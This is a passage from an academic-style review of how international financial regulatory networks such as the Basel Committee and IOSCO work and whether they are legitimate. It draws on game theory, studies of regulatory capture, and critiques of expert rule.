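The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defends insulated officials without asking for new norms. In *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?* (2004), he argues that critics measure international institutions against an ideal democracy that exists nowhere. In real democracies, most people have little time for politics and delegate many decisions for good reasons. They leave the approval of medicines to specialists because the work is technical, and let constitutional courts protect rights because a future majority might not. They also insulate some officials from pressure because small, well-organised groups can otherwise defeat the interests of the majority. Manufacturers who want a tariff, for instance, lobby harder than the many consumers who would each pay slightly more.

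Moravcsik concludes that officials at some distance from voters may represent them better. His practical test is whether established democracies widely accept the same kind of insulation from voters at home and whether the reasons for it apply abroad. He thinks the European Union passes. When he wrote, it could raise only about 1.3% of its members' combined economic output, and its ordinary laws needed 70 to 100% of the weighted votes of national governments. He warns against hastily extending this conclusion to other bodies.

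Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, go further and argue that international institutions can improve democracy at home by curbing special interests, protecting rights and raising the quality of debate. They accept that many existing institutions do none of these things. They were also writing about institutions based on formal agreements. Unlike the European Union, the Basel Committee has no treaty, court or elected parliament. The argument for delegation therefore applies to networks only where something else provides equivalent checks.

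### What the case depends on

To justify networks, Slaughter relies mainly on oversight at home, which works only if ministers and legislators know what their officials are agreeing to. Yet networks are quick because they are free from close control. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that Japanese officials used the 1988 capital accord to collude with foreign colleagues and gain more discretion at home. If he is right, the network weakened the oversight that is supposed to justify it. Slaughter answers that talk of a secret cabal does not fit the facts, because later attempts at common rules failed in both the Basel Committee and IOSCO. Those failures show that regulators often disagree, but they don't show that anyone was supervising them.

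The case also depends on experts wanting roughly what the public wants. Insulation protects officials from voters as well as lobbyists, so it helps the public only if officials would choose well when left alone. Supervisors may know better than anyone how much capital keeps a bank from failing, but they have no special knowledge of how much credit people would give up for that safety.

Finally, outsiders must be able to join, and joining must give them some influence. In the late 1990s the United States promoted a group of 22 finance ministries and central banks to bring developing countries into talks on financial reform. Other countries insisted on being included, and the group grew to 33 before shrinking to 20. IOSCO is open to securities regulators generally, but a committee from the larger markets did most of the important work. Slaughter acknowledges that being included does not guarantee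 being listened to. Admitting everyone also weakens the trust and peer pressure she relies on, because these work best in small groups whose members know one another.

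## The case that state power and industry interests decide

Slaughter relies on national legislatures to hold networked officials accountable. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier thinks this oversight prevents networks from solving hard problems. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he sets legitimacy aside and asks only whether networks work. He argues that regulators cannot pursue the best policy for the world because they answer to people at home. A bank supervisor's legislature can cut her budget or overrule her, and it hears from local banks when foreign rivals take their business. She will accept a common standard that helps her country as much as any other, but resist one that mostly helps another country. She will also be tempted to relax a standard that costs local banks money, especially if nobody abroad can tell.

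### Three games between regulators

Verdier sorts these problems into three types using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Ahdieh (2015) sets out the three games in *Coordination and Conflict* before disputing Verdier's conclusion. In the tables below, A and B are regulators in two countries. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and the numbers are only examples.

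Suppose first that A and B both review mergers and want companies to file a single form in both countries. Neither cares which form it is. Game theorists call this pure coordination.

| | B uses form 1 | B uses form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses form 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses form 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both regulators use the same form, neither gains by switching alone. Such an outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the table has two. The only difficulty is guessing what the other regulator will do. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem with two friends who must meet in New York but cannot contact each other. They do best to pick an obvious place, such as Grand Central Station. A network can make one form the obvious choice by recommending it, and needs no power to enforce it. Verdier puts information exchange and the development of best practice in this category.

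The next game is the battle of the sexes, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Suppose companies in A's country keep their accounts under American rules and companies in B's country under international rules.

| | B uses American rules | B uses international rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses American rules** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses international rules** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

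Both countries gain from a common standard, since even the one that switches gets 3 instead of 1. But the country that switches has to retrain its accountants and replace its software, so each prefers that the other switch. Verdier expects both to refuse. Governments that negotiate over many subjects could break the deadlock with a side payment. If A kept its rules and gave B something worth 1 in another field, each would end up with 4. Accounting regulators can't do this because they have nothing to offer outside accounting. According to Verdier, they either weaken the standard until everyone can accept it or adopt the one that powerful states favour.

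In the prisoner's dilemma, the parties agree on what they want, but each gains by cheating. Suppose A and B have both promised to apply a strict capital standard to their banks. The payoffs here come from *Games Commissions Play* (Licht 1999).

| | B applies the standard | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies the standard** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A loosens it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B applies the standard, A gets 4 by loosening it and 3 by applying it. If B loosens it, A gets 2 by loosening it too and 1 by applying it. Whatever B does, A is better off loosening the standard, and the same is true for B. They therefore end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both applied it. A penalty of more than 1 for loosening would remove the incentive, but a network has no authority to impose one.

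Regular meetings help somewhat. If B would respond to A's cheating by permanently loosening its own rules, A would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year. A then does better by keeping its promise, as long as it values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff this year. But B has to notice the cheating, and a foreign colleague can see little when a supervisor goes easy on her banks' doubtful loans. Verdier concludes that such agreements tend to break down.

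### How much conflict a network can handle

Ahdieh accepts that networks may be too weak to solve a true prisoner's dilemma, but he disputes Verdier's account of rival standards. He argues that regulators who disagree about accounting rules still prefer either standard to none, so they have no reason to break an agreement once they reach it. Each regulator's choice depends on what she expects the others to do, and networks are good at shaping expectations. Members can show how firmly they are committed to a standard, or promote it until everyone expects it to win. The losing side can also save face, because yielding to IOSCO looks better at home than yielding to the American securities regulator.

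Ahdieh's example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which resisted international accounting standards for years but became more receptive to them as they grew more likely to dominate. It even let foreign companies use them in reports to American investors. The example is imperfect, since the board that writes those standards consists of private experts, as he acknowledges.

Ahdieh's argument shows that a network can settle a contest between standards, but not that the settlement will be even-handed, and he accepts that strong states use networks to exert power. *International regulatory interaction* points out that the usual table assumes both states want a common standard equally. Suppose instead that A has such a large home market that it would get 4 without any common standard, while B would still get 1. A would now rather have no common standard than adopt B's rules, so it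 keeps its own rules whatever B does, and B must adopt them or go without. The game is no longer one of coordination because only one outcome is stable, and A's market determines that outcome even if a network announces it.

Much also depends on which game regulators are playing, and Licht argues that the prisoner's dilemma fits only a few of the problems in securities regulation. A regulator may hold back from prosecuting insider trading only because she fears that others will do nothing while her own market loses business. If she would prosecute once she knew that they would too, a network can reassure her without penalizing anyone. Outsiders can easily mistake her for a cheat, who would hold back even if the others prosecuted.

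### Mergers, securities and banks

Verdier tests his theory on three networks. The International Competition Network has the easiest task. It has reduced procedural delays and inconsistencies when several authorities review the same merger, which benefits all of them. Agreement on the substance of competition law would be much harder. Countries disagree, for example, about whether a manufacturer may set the price shops charge for its goods, and each would want the others to change their law.

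IOSCO has done well where its members want the same thing. Regulators in developed markets all want to catch people who commit fraud from abroad, so they help one another. But many offshore financial centres attract business by offering looser and less transparent rules, and they would lose some of that business if they cooperated fully. Verdier observes that powerful countries coerced these centres through the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States led a campaign in which the task force threatened uncooperative centres with blacklisting and sanctions.

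This episode qualifies Verdier's claim that networks cannot enforce their rules. The Financial Action Task Force could enforce its rules because its strongest members controlled access to markets that the offshore centres needed. The episode counts even more against Slaughter's view that members of a network could rely on persuasion.

The Basel Committee faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Verdier grants that the 1988 accord raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the committee could do almost nothing to stop this.

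By contrast, Murphy and Skinner (2025) report in *Sovereignty and Legitimacy in International Banking Law* that national rules typically depart from the committee's standards in only minor ways. Both accounts may be right, because a country can copy a rule closely and enforce it leniently. Members may also have softened a standard before adopting it, in which case they can follow it closely without much difficulty.

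### Zaring's defence

The legal scholar David Zaring replied to Verdier the same year in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, on the law blog Opinio Juris. He thought Verdier was judging networks against perfect compliance, which no international institution achieves, since states also break treaties and ignore international custom. The useful question is whether networks fail more often than the alternatives, which three case studies cannot show. Zaring gave more weight to the Basel Committee's early success than to its later quarrels, and listed accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug regulation among the achievements of networks.

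He also doubted that broad political bargains work better. Most of the world joined the United Nations and the Law of the Sea Convention, and in his view this breadth made them slow and often inactive. He made an exception for the World Trade Organization. He answered the complaint that networks merely coordinate by comparing them to parties to a contract, who also sign only because each expects to gain. He added that a firm that makes a single product can still do business, and that specialists may spot a useful agreement that diplomats at a summit would miss.

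Zaring conceded that the Basel Committee and IOSCO had contributed almost nothing in the financial crisis then under way, and that heads of government in the G20 had led the response. He still approved of networks, but with reservations.

His demand for a comparison is fair, but finance offers little to compare networks with. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, explains why. The planners who met at Bretton Woods in 1944 to design the post-war economy expected governments to keep tight control of private capital flows, so they created bodies for exchange rates and development loans but none to regulate international banks. Their system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, and capital began to move freely. In 1974 the failure of several banks, including Herstatt in Germany, disrupted lending between banks. Central bankers responded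 with the means they had, but they had no authority to bind their countries. If this history is right, the survival of networks in finance is weak evidence that they work better than a treaty organisation would, because governments never set one up.

### Who wanted the first Basel accord

The 1988 accord is the best-known success of any financial network, so its origins matter to both sides. If supervisors adopted it because they had come to understand bank failure in the same way, it supports Haas and Slaughter. But two studies by political scientists give power a larger role in its adoption.

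The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s left big American and British banks short of capital. Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, reports that central bankers agreed that a run on a single international bank could lead to a worldwide catastrophe, but did not at first agree on what to do about it. In Haas's terms, they shared a causal belief but lacked a common policy enterprise. Kapstein attributes the eventual capital standard to the United States and Britain, which shared a purpose and had the power to press for it.

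American and British regulators faced conflicting demands at home from the public and the banks. The political scientist David Singer, whose work Verdier draws on, describes regulators as looking for a "win-set", a range of rules that both the public and the industry will tolerate. Banks fail and voters get angry if rules are too lax, but banks complain of losing business to foreigners if rules are too strict. Suppose that after a crisis the legislature will accept nothing below 7% capital, while banks facing Japanese competition will accept no more than 6%. No rule satisfies both. If an international agreement holds Japanese banks to the same standard, however, American banks may tolerate 8%, and the regulator can choose anything from 7 to 8%.

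In January 1987, American and British authorities agreed on a standard between themselves. Banks from other countries then had reason to fear that they would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The other members of the Basel Committee agreed to a common framework the following year.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) go further, arguing in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American policymakers proposed the accord to solve their political problem at home and to shift income from Japanese to American commercial banks. They conclude that the accord offered no joint gains, and that others accepted it only after the United States used its financial market power to remove the option of keeping the status quo.

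A government may agree to something that harms it if refusing would harm it more. Suppose that the old rules are worth 3 to Japan and the accord is worth 2, so Japan refuses the accord. If keeping the old rules now means losing business in New York, so that they are worth only 1, Japan accepts the accord even though it ends up worse off than when it started. Researchers cannot distinguish such an agreement from one that benefits everyone by counting signatures or adopting countries.

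The claim that there were no joint gains is harder to accept than the claim that the United States applied pressure. The collapse of a large international bank would have hurt all the countries involved, and capital ratios did rise after 1988. A rule can make the system safer and still put most of the cost on one country. Kapstein's account, which combines power and purpose, allows for this, so it is the safer reading. But neither study finds that expert consensus alone would have produced the accord.

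In the early 1990s IOSCO tried to agree on capital standards for securities firms, a task similar to setting them for banks, and failed. Singer attributes the failure to the lack of strong political demand for such rules in any major country at the time. Securities regulators had expertise and a network, but they faced no banking crisis that angered voters and no foreign competitor that their firms wanted to restrain. Two cases cannot prove that domestic politics decides when regulators want an agreement, since securities firms differ from banks in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with that view.

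### Did the banks capture Basel II?

In the 1990s critics of the 1988 accord complained that its risk weights were crude compared with the largest banks' own methods of measuring risk. The Basel Committee proposed a replacement, Basel II, in 1999 and adopted the final version in 2004. Basel II let large banks calculate the risk of each loan partly from their own estimates, such as how likely the borrower was to default, so a bank that produced lower estimates would need less capital. Verdier wrote in 2009 that banking interests had essentially driven the reform and that the financial crisis had exposed its flaws.

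Many scholars call such an outcome regulatory capture, meaning that regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's influence. To establish capture in this sense, a researcher has to show that the industry gained, that the public lost, and, hardest of all, that industry pressure was the cause.

Banks have the means to influence regulators. Moravcsik argues that small groups with a lot at stake lobby hardest, and this applies to banks because banking has become very concentrated. The five largest American banks held 17% of the industry's assets in 1970 and 52% in 2010. Nearly all the comments that regulators received on Basel II came from the industry. When American regulators later held meetings about a rule limiting banks' trading on their own account, financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for 93.1% of those meetings,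 while public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups accounted for 6.9%. Verdier collects all these figures, which measure access but not how often the banks got their way.

Two studies from 2012 reach opposite conclusions about the banking industry's influence on Basel II. In *From Failure to Failure*, Ranjit Lall finds that large international banks won because they reached the Basel Committee before it had settled the main lines of the accord. Smaller banks and banks from emerging markets arrived later and could change less. In *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, Kevin Young finds that industry groups had plenty of access to the committee, but that it turned down many of their requests.

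Lall and Young measure different things, so both can be right. Lall compares large banks with their rivals, looking at who gained from the accord and when each group got involved. Young compares what the lobbyists asked for with what the committee did. Suppose that large banks make ten requests and the committee grants three, one of which is permission to use their own risk estimates. That permission may be worth more to them than the other nine requests together. A count of wins and losses misses this unless each request is weighted by its value. It can also miss influence over the first draft, because banks don't need to lobby for something the draft already contains.

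Lall's approach has the opposite weakness. An accord that suits large banks does not prove that they brought it about. Supervisors had their own reasons to replace the 1988 weights, which banks had learned to get round by securitising loans. The US Federal Reserve, which provided much of the impetus for Basel II, may have wanted more accurate rules, or it may have absorbed the views of the large banks it supervised. Records of what its officials thought before the banks approached them would help show which explanation is right.

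There is also a good deal of conflict within industry. Lall (2014), in *Distributional Consequences*, describes intense battles over Basel II and its successor Basel III between large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks from emerging markets. Governments also intervened. The German chancellor Gerhard Schröder said he would not support Basel II unless it gave more favourable treatment to loans to small and medium-sized firms, which are central to German industry. The final version did so. A theory in which large international banks always win would not predict this concession.

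The evidence therefore fits unequal influence better than outright capture. Verdier himself wrote in 2013 that he was not proposing a theory in which the industry systematically imposes its preferences. Large banks had more influence than anyone else outside government, particularly over the basic design of Basel II, but supervisors and heads of government could refuse them.

### What the powerful will tolerate

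Verdier's later article turns these findings into a general account of international financial regulation, in which national regulators, large financial firms and the governments of the great economic powers matter most. Regulators want to keep their discretion at home, so they avoid binding commitments and dislike judging one another. Large firms want access to foreign markets and low compliance costs. Great powers prefer a patchwork of informal bodies because they can take each issue to whichever forum suits them. When they became concerned about money laundering, they took the issue to the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force, which they could control more easily than larger bodies. Verdier finds that initiatives usually succeed when at least one of the three groups strongly supports them and the others go along. He describes most of the resulting rules as the "lowest common denominator".

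If state power and industry interests decide policy, the limits of acceptable policy mark what powerful states and firms will accept. The Basel Committee's 1975 agreement on international banks, known as the Concordat, shows where such a limit can lie. It made a bank's home country mainly responsible for supervising its solvency, including that of its foreign branches. It expressly left open which country should lend to the bank in an emergency or compensate its depositors. Regulators could divide up the work of supervision, but they had no authority to commit their taxpayers' money. Decades later, governments still had no effective joint method for winding up an international bank, so each tended to seize the assets within its reach for local creditors. A common procedure was a known and technically plausible idea, but it would have required governments to give up control when they most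 wanted it.

Influence over the agenda can narrow the options without anyone rejecting a proposal. Basel II dominated the committee's work for most of the 2000s. Verdier suggests that this may have kept the committee from working on other problems, such as whether banks had enough ready cash and how to close failed banks.

This account also explains why an option can become respectable without new evidence in its favour. After a crisis, voters demand stricter rules and regulators come to see higher capital requirements as feasible. In good years the industry regains its influence and the same requirements seem excessive. Expert opinion may move too, since a crisis teaches people something about risk. But learning is a poor explanation for these shifts if the range of acceptable rules shrinks again once the public stops paying attention.

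Verdier's rule is hard to test because researchers can seldom observe acquiescence directly. They are tempted to infer it from an initiative's success, which would make the rule fit any outcome. To test it properly, they would have to record what regulators, firms and great powers wanted before the talks began and compare that with the agreement. Verdier also accepts that regulators can raise standards against the industry's wishes after a crisis, although he expects the gains to fade.

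Experts still matter in this account. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, treats an epistemic community as a coalition of believers that tries to grow until it can get its policy adopted. Its members can change what negotiators think they stand to gain or lose, and so widen or shift the range of agreements that all sides would accept. But he insists that they exert this influence through bargaining, which Haas's approach hardly analyses. Atmospheric scientists could persuade a government that banning ozone-destroying gases was in its interest, but someone with a market or a vote to offer still had to win over governments that remained unconvinced.

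## The case that closed expert rule lacks legitimacy

Even if bank supervisors settled every question by honest argument, with no pressure from great powers or large banks, several scholars of expertise would still question their right to decide. Some object that the people affected are absent from the discussion, or that technical language hides choices about values. Others point out that citizens cannot check what experts tell them, or that politics helps determine who counts as an expert. Some of these objections apply only to closed networks, while others apply to any body of experts, however open.

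### Discussion among like-minded officials

Baker objects that the networks that govern finance leave people out. He starts from the political scientist Thomas Risse, who asked when people argue to find the right answer rather than to win a bargain. In Risse's account, they need to see a matter from one another's perspective, share a view of the world and treat one another as equals. Everyone with an interest in the matter should also be able to take part. Baker thinks this last condition conflicts with the others. In an unequal world, few people share the same training, vocabulary and standing, so the discussions that go best often exclude almost everyone.

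He sets four tests for calling a forum transgovernmental:

1. The participants share some aims, beliefs, norms and working habits.
2. National positions soften and move towards consensus as the participants keep meeting.
3. The delegates' views and ways of reasoning differ clearly from those of other people in their own countries.
4. They can act to some degree without central direction.

A forum has to pass all four. Baker finds that the main financial networks do so to varying degrees, although lobbying by national banks causes more conflict in the Basel Committee than among senior G7 officials.

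Baker (2009), in *Deliberative equality and the transgovernmental politics of the global financial architecture*, calls transgovernmentalism "incompatible with deliberative equality", one of Slaughter's five norms, because finance officials rely on shared aims to reach consensus. Deliberative equality requires that someone speak for the workers their proposals affect. If a labour ministry official joined the finance officials and asked what each proposal would do to employment, they could no longer take their shared aims for granted, and consensus would come more slowly, if at all.

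The debate after the Asian financial crisis shows that who takes part in policy discussions can affect the outcome. Baker draws on Leslie Elliott Armijo, who sorted the participants into four camps: transparency advocates, stabilisers, laissez-faire liberals and opponents of globalisation. Transparency advocates blamed poor information and wanted borrowing countries to disclose more. Stabilisers blamed the speed and scale of speculative flows, which was an argument for capital controls (limits on moving money across borders). Finance ministries and central banks in the leading economies took the transparency view, and it prevailed. In 1999 a United Nations task force proposed keeping capital controls as a permanent safeguard and letting the IMF authorise a halt to debt payments in a crisis. According to Baker, such proposals got little attention.

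He may overstate how far officials had closed the question. In a footnote he quotes Eisuke Sakakibara, a senior Japanese finance official, who wrote in 1999 that every G7 country accepted controls on turbulent inflows in some circumstances, and might accept controls on outflows as an exception. So officials would still consider capital controls, but a government that wanted them had to make a special case.

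Baker thinks inviting more countries would not solve the problem. When the G20 brought in emerging markets, they were represented by finance ministries and central banks that mostly shared the outlook of their G7 counterparts. He would prefer a forum of 30 to 40 people in which ministries of labour, welfare and industry take turns with finance ministries, joined by the United Nations and by academic economists who disagree with one another. He objects to the narrow choice of experts rather than to expertise itself, and points out that labour ministries also employ competent economists.

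Baker's claim of incompatibility also depends partly on how he defines a transgovernmental network. A forum that must consist of people who reason differently from their compatriots cannot represent everyone affected. But under Keohane and Nye's looser definition, the ministries in his mixed forum could still form such a network. Baker has identified a fault in the finance networks that other networks don't necessarily share.

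The political economist Eleni Tsingou compares the people who write financial rules to a club. The Group of Thirty, for example, is part think tank and part advocacy group, and its members are active in both public office and private finance. In *The Club Rules in Global Financial Governance* (2014), Tsingou asks why the long list of reforms after the 2008 crisis left so much unchanged, including the privileged position of financial institutions. She answers that the ideas for reform came from the same community that had shaped the old rules, and that its club-like habits determined which ideas and people entered the discussion. Its members dealt with the most urgent dangers but did not produce a comprehensive reform. Verdier would expect much the same result from industry pressure and regulators' wish to keep their discretion, so the result alone cannot show that the club mattered. Tsingou's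 case would be stronger if officials had ignored radical reforms that no bank had yet opposed.

Clubs are also hard to reconcile with Haas's theory, in which experts advise governments. Littoz-Monnet's *Studying the Assembling of Expertise in Global Governance* (2025) quotes Tsingou's remark that the concept of an epistemic community fails if the community and the people it advises "are the same".

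In 2000, the political scientists William Coleman and Tony Porter assessed financial regulation more broadly against six democratic principles: transparency, openness to participation, quality of discussion, representation, effectiveness and fairness. They found that transparency had been poor but was improving. Officials from the Group of Ten dominated, and regulators from emerging markets took part only as far as those officials allowed. Because so many bodies shared the work, there were few chances to debate who should bear the risks and the costs of a crisis. Hardly anyone discussed fairness. Brassett and Tsingou (2011), in *The politics of legitimate global governance*, judged that the main findings still held after the 2008 crisis. Wider membership and more open debate could remedy most of these faults.

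### Value choices in technical language

The legal scholar David Kennedy (2005) raises a problem that new members would not solve. In *Challenging Expert Rule*, he argues that the public watches presidents and summits while experts in the background manage the rules that do much to determine who gets what. These experts talk about best practice and necessity, and usually believe their expertise leaves them no choice. He thinks they often have more choice than they believe.

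He gives the example of trade officials who must decide whether low wages give an exporter an unfair advantage. They first have to assume that some wage is normal. Suppose a Mexican factory makes a shirt for $8, of which $2 is wages. At Mexico's legal minimum wage, which the authorities do not enforce, the wages would come to $3. An American factory makes the same shirt for $12, of which $6 is wages. The officials measure the unfair advantage as the normal wage cost minus the actual one, and charge a duty of that amount.

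| Wage treated as normal | Unfair advantage, and duty | Cost of the Mexican shirt in the United States | Saving against the American shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Mexican factory pays | $0 | $8 | $4 |
| Mexico's legal minimum | $1 | $9 | $3 |
| What the American factory pays | $4 | $12 | $0 |

The first measure benefits American shoppers and Mexican workers, but the American factory loses orders. Under the last, the factory keeps its customers, but shoppers pay $4 more and the Mexican workers may lose their jobs. The subtraction is correct in every row. Economists can estimate how many jobs each choice would eliminate, but those estimates don't establish whose wage is normal. Officials have to decide that, and in Kennedy's words, "Deciding what is 'normal' and what is not is rulership".

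He argues that the World Trade Organization routinely makes such decisions when it settles disputes, and that the results allow many low-wage strategies. Campaigners for better pay have pressed for a global charter of labour standards and largely ignored these less visible rules.

Much also depends on which experts are asked. Kennedy suggests that a specialist in public international law will see low pay as a matter of missing treaties and weak enforcement, while a trade lawyer will ask how countries with different labour rules can trade without undue restrictions. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish professor of international law who previously advised his country's foreign ministry for almost 20 years, thinks that people exploit these differences. His essay *The politics of international law* describes a "politics of definition", in which people put a problem into a new expert language to gain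 control over it. In *The Politics of Global Lawmaking* (Koskenniemi and Nouwen, 2022), he tells Sarah Nouwen that legal languages such as those of trade, investment and cyber law give power to very different actors and often serve contradictory aims.

Koskenniemi told Kipp (2026), in *The Difficult Target*, that particular institutions are predictably biased in certain types of case, and that competent lawyers choose where to bring a claim accordingly. Much of this happens in financial, environmental and technical bodies that seldom make the news.

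Kennedy and Koskenniemi's criticism applies to open networks as well as closed ones. Even if the trade officials met in public and published every document, they would still have to choose a normal wage. Kennedy calls participation and transparency important but says they are not his central focus. He wants governments to keep using experts, but he wants those experts to notice when they are free to choose and to take responsibility for the choice. This might make an official more careful, but it would not give the Mexican workers or the American shoppers any say.

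Kennedy acknowledges that bias is hard to prove. Free-market economists, for instance, accept that markets sometimes fail, and they can read that exception broadly or narrowly. A critic who accuses them of favouring employers has to show how they apply it, which requires a good deal of economics. People who look for the politics in expertise therefore tend to end up calling for more expertise.

*The Representation Gap*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, makes a related objection to critical international lawyers. It argues that without a theory of representation their prescriptions "cannot distinguish the left from the right", though it does not dispute their diagnosis. The objection also applies to Kennedy. Showing that experts have made a political choice does not settle who should make it instead, and an authoritarian president could use the same argument to dismiss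 an inconvenient central bank.

### Claims that citizens cannot check

Even if the trade officials announced which wage they had treated as normal and why, voters would still have to judge the accompanying technical claims, such as how many jobs a duty would save, and most cannot. According to *In the Name of Reason* in The Book Review India, the philosopher Stephen Turner holds that the growing importance of specialised knowledge makes politics less democratic. Democratic debate depends on citizens being able to weigh the arguments put to them. Even when a model of bank losses is published, a voter who cannot follow it can only decide whether to trust the people who built it.

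Turner (2001), in *What is the Problem with Experts?*, nevertheless defends experts. Following the sociologist Robert Merton, he observes that cognitive authority, the authority of people whom others believe because of what they seem to know, depends on acceptance. The public can refuse to believe an expert, and many people who claim expertise never win acceptance. Turner examines a type of expert who seems to escape this test, and still concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can in principle coexist. Agassi (2015), in *Experts within Democracy*, even complains that Turner's enthusiasm for rationality sets standards that a democracy cannot always meet.

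The inequality Turner describes affects all expertise, but he does not think it makes all expertise illegitimate. The public does need some way to judge experts, however. People can judge bridge engineers by whether their bridges stand. Bank supervisors are much harder to judge by results, because serious crises are rare and have many causes. Public disagreement among experts helps, since voters who cannot follow a dispute can still see that there is one. A network that settles its disputes in private and publishes only the consensus removes this evidence. Its experts can also win acceptance more easily from other officials than from the public.

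### How experts get their authority

The science studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff asks the prior question of how anyone comes to count as an expert. She uses the term co-production for the idea that societies settle what counts as knowledge at the same time as they settle who has authority, so that each supports the other. Littoz-Monnet, who draws on her work, quotes her view that expertise "frequently incorporates popular conceptions (and misconceptions) of relevance and reliability". Jasanoff adds that expertise commonly reflects the social and material positions of the people in dispute.

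The bank capital rules fit this description. Once governments accepted records of past losses as the test of a safe loan, the supervisors who held those records became the authorities on bank safety and could then require banks to supply more similar data. Farmers worried about village credit had no such records and no standing to ask anyone to collect them.

In Haas's theory, experts first agree on what they know and then take it to ministers. Littoz-Monnet doubts that the two steps are so separate. The same people often work for universities, governments and companies, at once or in turn, and they cite the same few reports until the claims in them seem beyond dispute.

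Co-production weakens the defence that experts need no political justification because their authority comes from knowledge alone. If politics helped to decide whose knowledge counts, people who lost out can reasonably ask to reopen the question. But co-production describes all knowledge, including the critics' own, so it cannot show by itself that a closed network is less legitimate than an open one. It also doesn't make experts' claims false. Chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone regardless of who has the authority to say so, and Littoz-Monnet herself denies that "anything goes".

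### Whether governments can refuse

Defenders of networks can reply that soft law is not binding, so an elected government can reject a standard it dislikes and voters keep the last word. Coleman and Porter's assessment gives this some support. They found that informal rules made it harder to secure compliance with strong, detailed standards, which suggests that networks have limited power even over their own members.

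Critics answer that refusing is expensive. Kennedy quotes the trade law scholar John Jackson, who asked how sovereign a country is if it depends so heavily on trade that its government cannot readily influence interest rates or carry out its preferred tax policy. If a government owes $10 billion and lenders charge it half a percentage point more because it has rejected a banking code, it will pay an extra $50 million a year once it has refinanced the whole debt.

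The cost is not always unfair. Lenders might charge the extra $50 million even without the code if the country's banks really are riskier. But if the banks are just as safe under different rules, and lenders are judging risk by whether the country follows the code, then the country is paying for disagreeing with the network. The members of the Financial Action Task Force went further by threatening to blacklist offshore centres, because they wanted to penalise refusal. Jackson's question shows that dependent countries have little room to refuse, but not how often the cost of refusing is unfair.

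Rejecting a network's standard also takes work. Koskenniemi told Kipp that a legal claim may prevail simply because challenging it seems "pointless or too arduous". A small finance ministry that wanted a different rule for its banks would have to match the years of research behind the network's standard.

A better answer to the defenders, which also applies to rich countries, is that their reply treats a government as a single actor. Keohane and Nye had warned against this. A minister deciding whether to reject a Basel standard will probably ask her bank supervisors, who may have helped write it. If they can apply the standard under their existing powers, the question may never reach her or the legislature. The legislature can still overrule the supervisors, but only if it learns what they have done. The freedom to refuse therefore gives voters a real check only when someone outside the network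 knows what the officials have agreed and can explain the alternatives.

### Who can pay for evidence

Littoz-Monnet's 2025 chapter describes how international organisations, under pressure to include more people, can steer their consultations. They may invite large, well-known campaign groups and leave out more contentious ones, or put some guests on the panel and the rest in the audience. They can also restate a critic's demand so that it fits existing plans. Discussion in their expert groups tends to stay on technical points and leave the political implications aside. Urgency probably makes this worse. Eijking (2026), in *Time frames*, notes that experts are most prominent in global governance during crises, when organisations want "timely" knowledge and have little time to consult outsiders.

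*Bringing the Economic Back!* (Littoz-Monnet, Montes Ruiz and Uribe, 2026) argues that the production of expertise is moving from international organisations and public research towards technology and drug companies, consultancies and foundations, which own the data and the means to analyse it. The World Bank has added data compiled by private businesses to its own. In global health, the Gates Foundation funds the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which has a privileged relationship with the medical journal *The Lancet*. The journal publishes the institute's estimates and studies based on them.

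These private centres also influence what counts as good evidence, favouring measures such as cost-effectiveness and return on investment. A clinic in a remote village that costs more per patient than one in a city looks worse by these measures, even if the villagers have nowhere else to go. Campaigners who want a hearing must produce the same kind of evidence, which takes trained staff, databases and donors. A farmers' association could therefore win a place at the meeting and still have nothing the others would treat as evidence. Baker's remedy, a wider range of members, would not be enough for such a group unless somebody also paid for its research.

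The argument covers many fields and does not measure how far private data changed any particular decision. Some of its examples, such as the logos and branding guidelines for the United Nations development goals, show how organisations advertise their work more than how they reach conclusions. Littoz-Monnet and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. Climate scientists keep their authority over the science in the intergovernmental climate panel, some food movements have successfully promoted knowledge that rejects market values altogether, and international organisations remain central sources of expertise in trade and finance. The last exception matters for Baker and Tsingou because their evidence comes from finance, where public officials still make many of the decisions. Letting other people into those officials' meetings could therefore still make a difference.

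## The case that fair procedures can make expert networks legitimate

Democracies already let unelected officials make many rules. A food safety agency, for example, may decide how much pesticide can remain on an apple. It usually has to follow administrative law, which governs how officials use the powers a legislature gives them. The agency may have to publish a draft, consider comments and explain its decision, and a grower who thinks it acted unlawfully can go to court. Citizens who can't assess the toxicology can still check whether the agency followed these procedures. Several lawyers and political theorists think similar duties could give international networks a right to govern without a world parliament.

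### Administrative law beyond the state

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argue that much of what international bodies do is administration. The Basel Committee, for example, writes general rules without making treaties, much as a national agency writes rules without passing laws. They use "global administrative law" to mean the principles and practices that make such bodies accountable by promoting transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and review. It concerns how a body decides and doesn't dictate the content of its rules. They apply it to informal networks as well as formal organisations, and to national regulators who carry out international standards.

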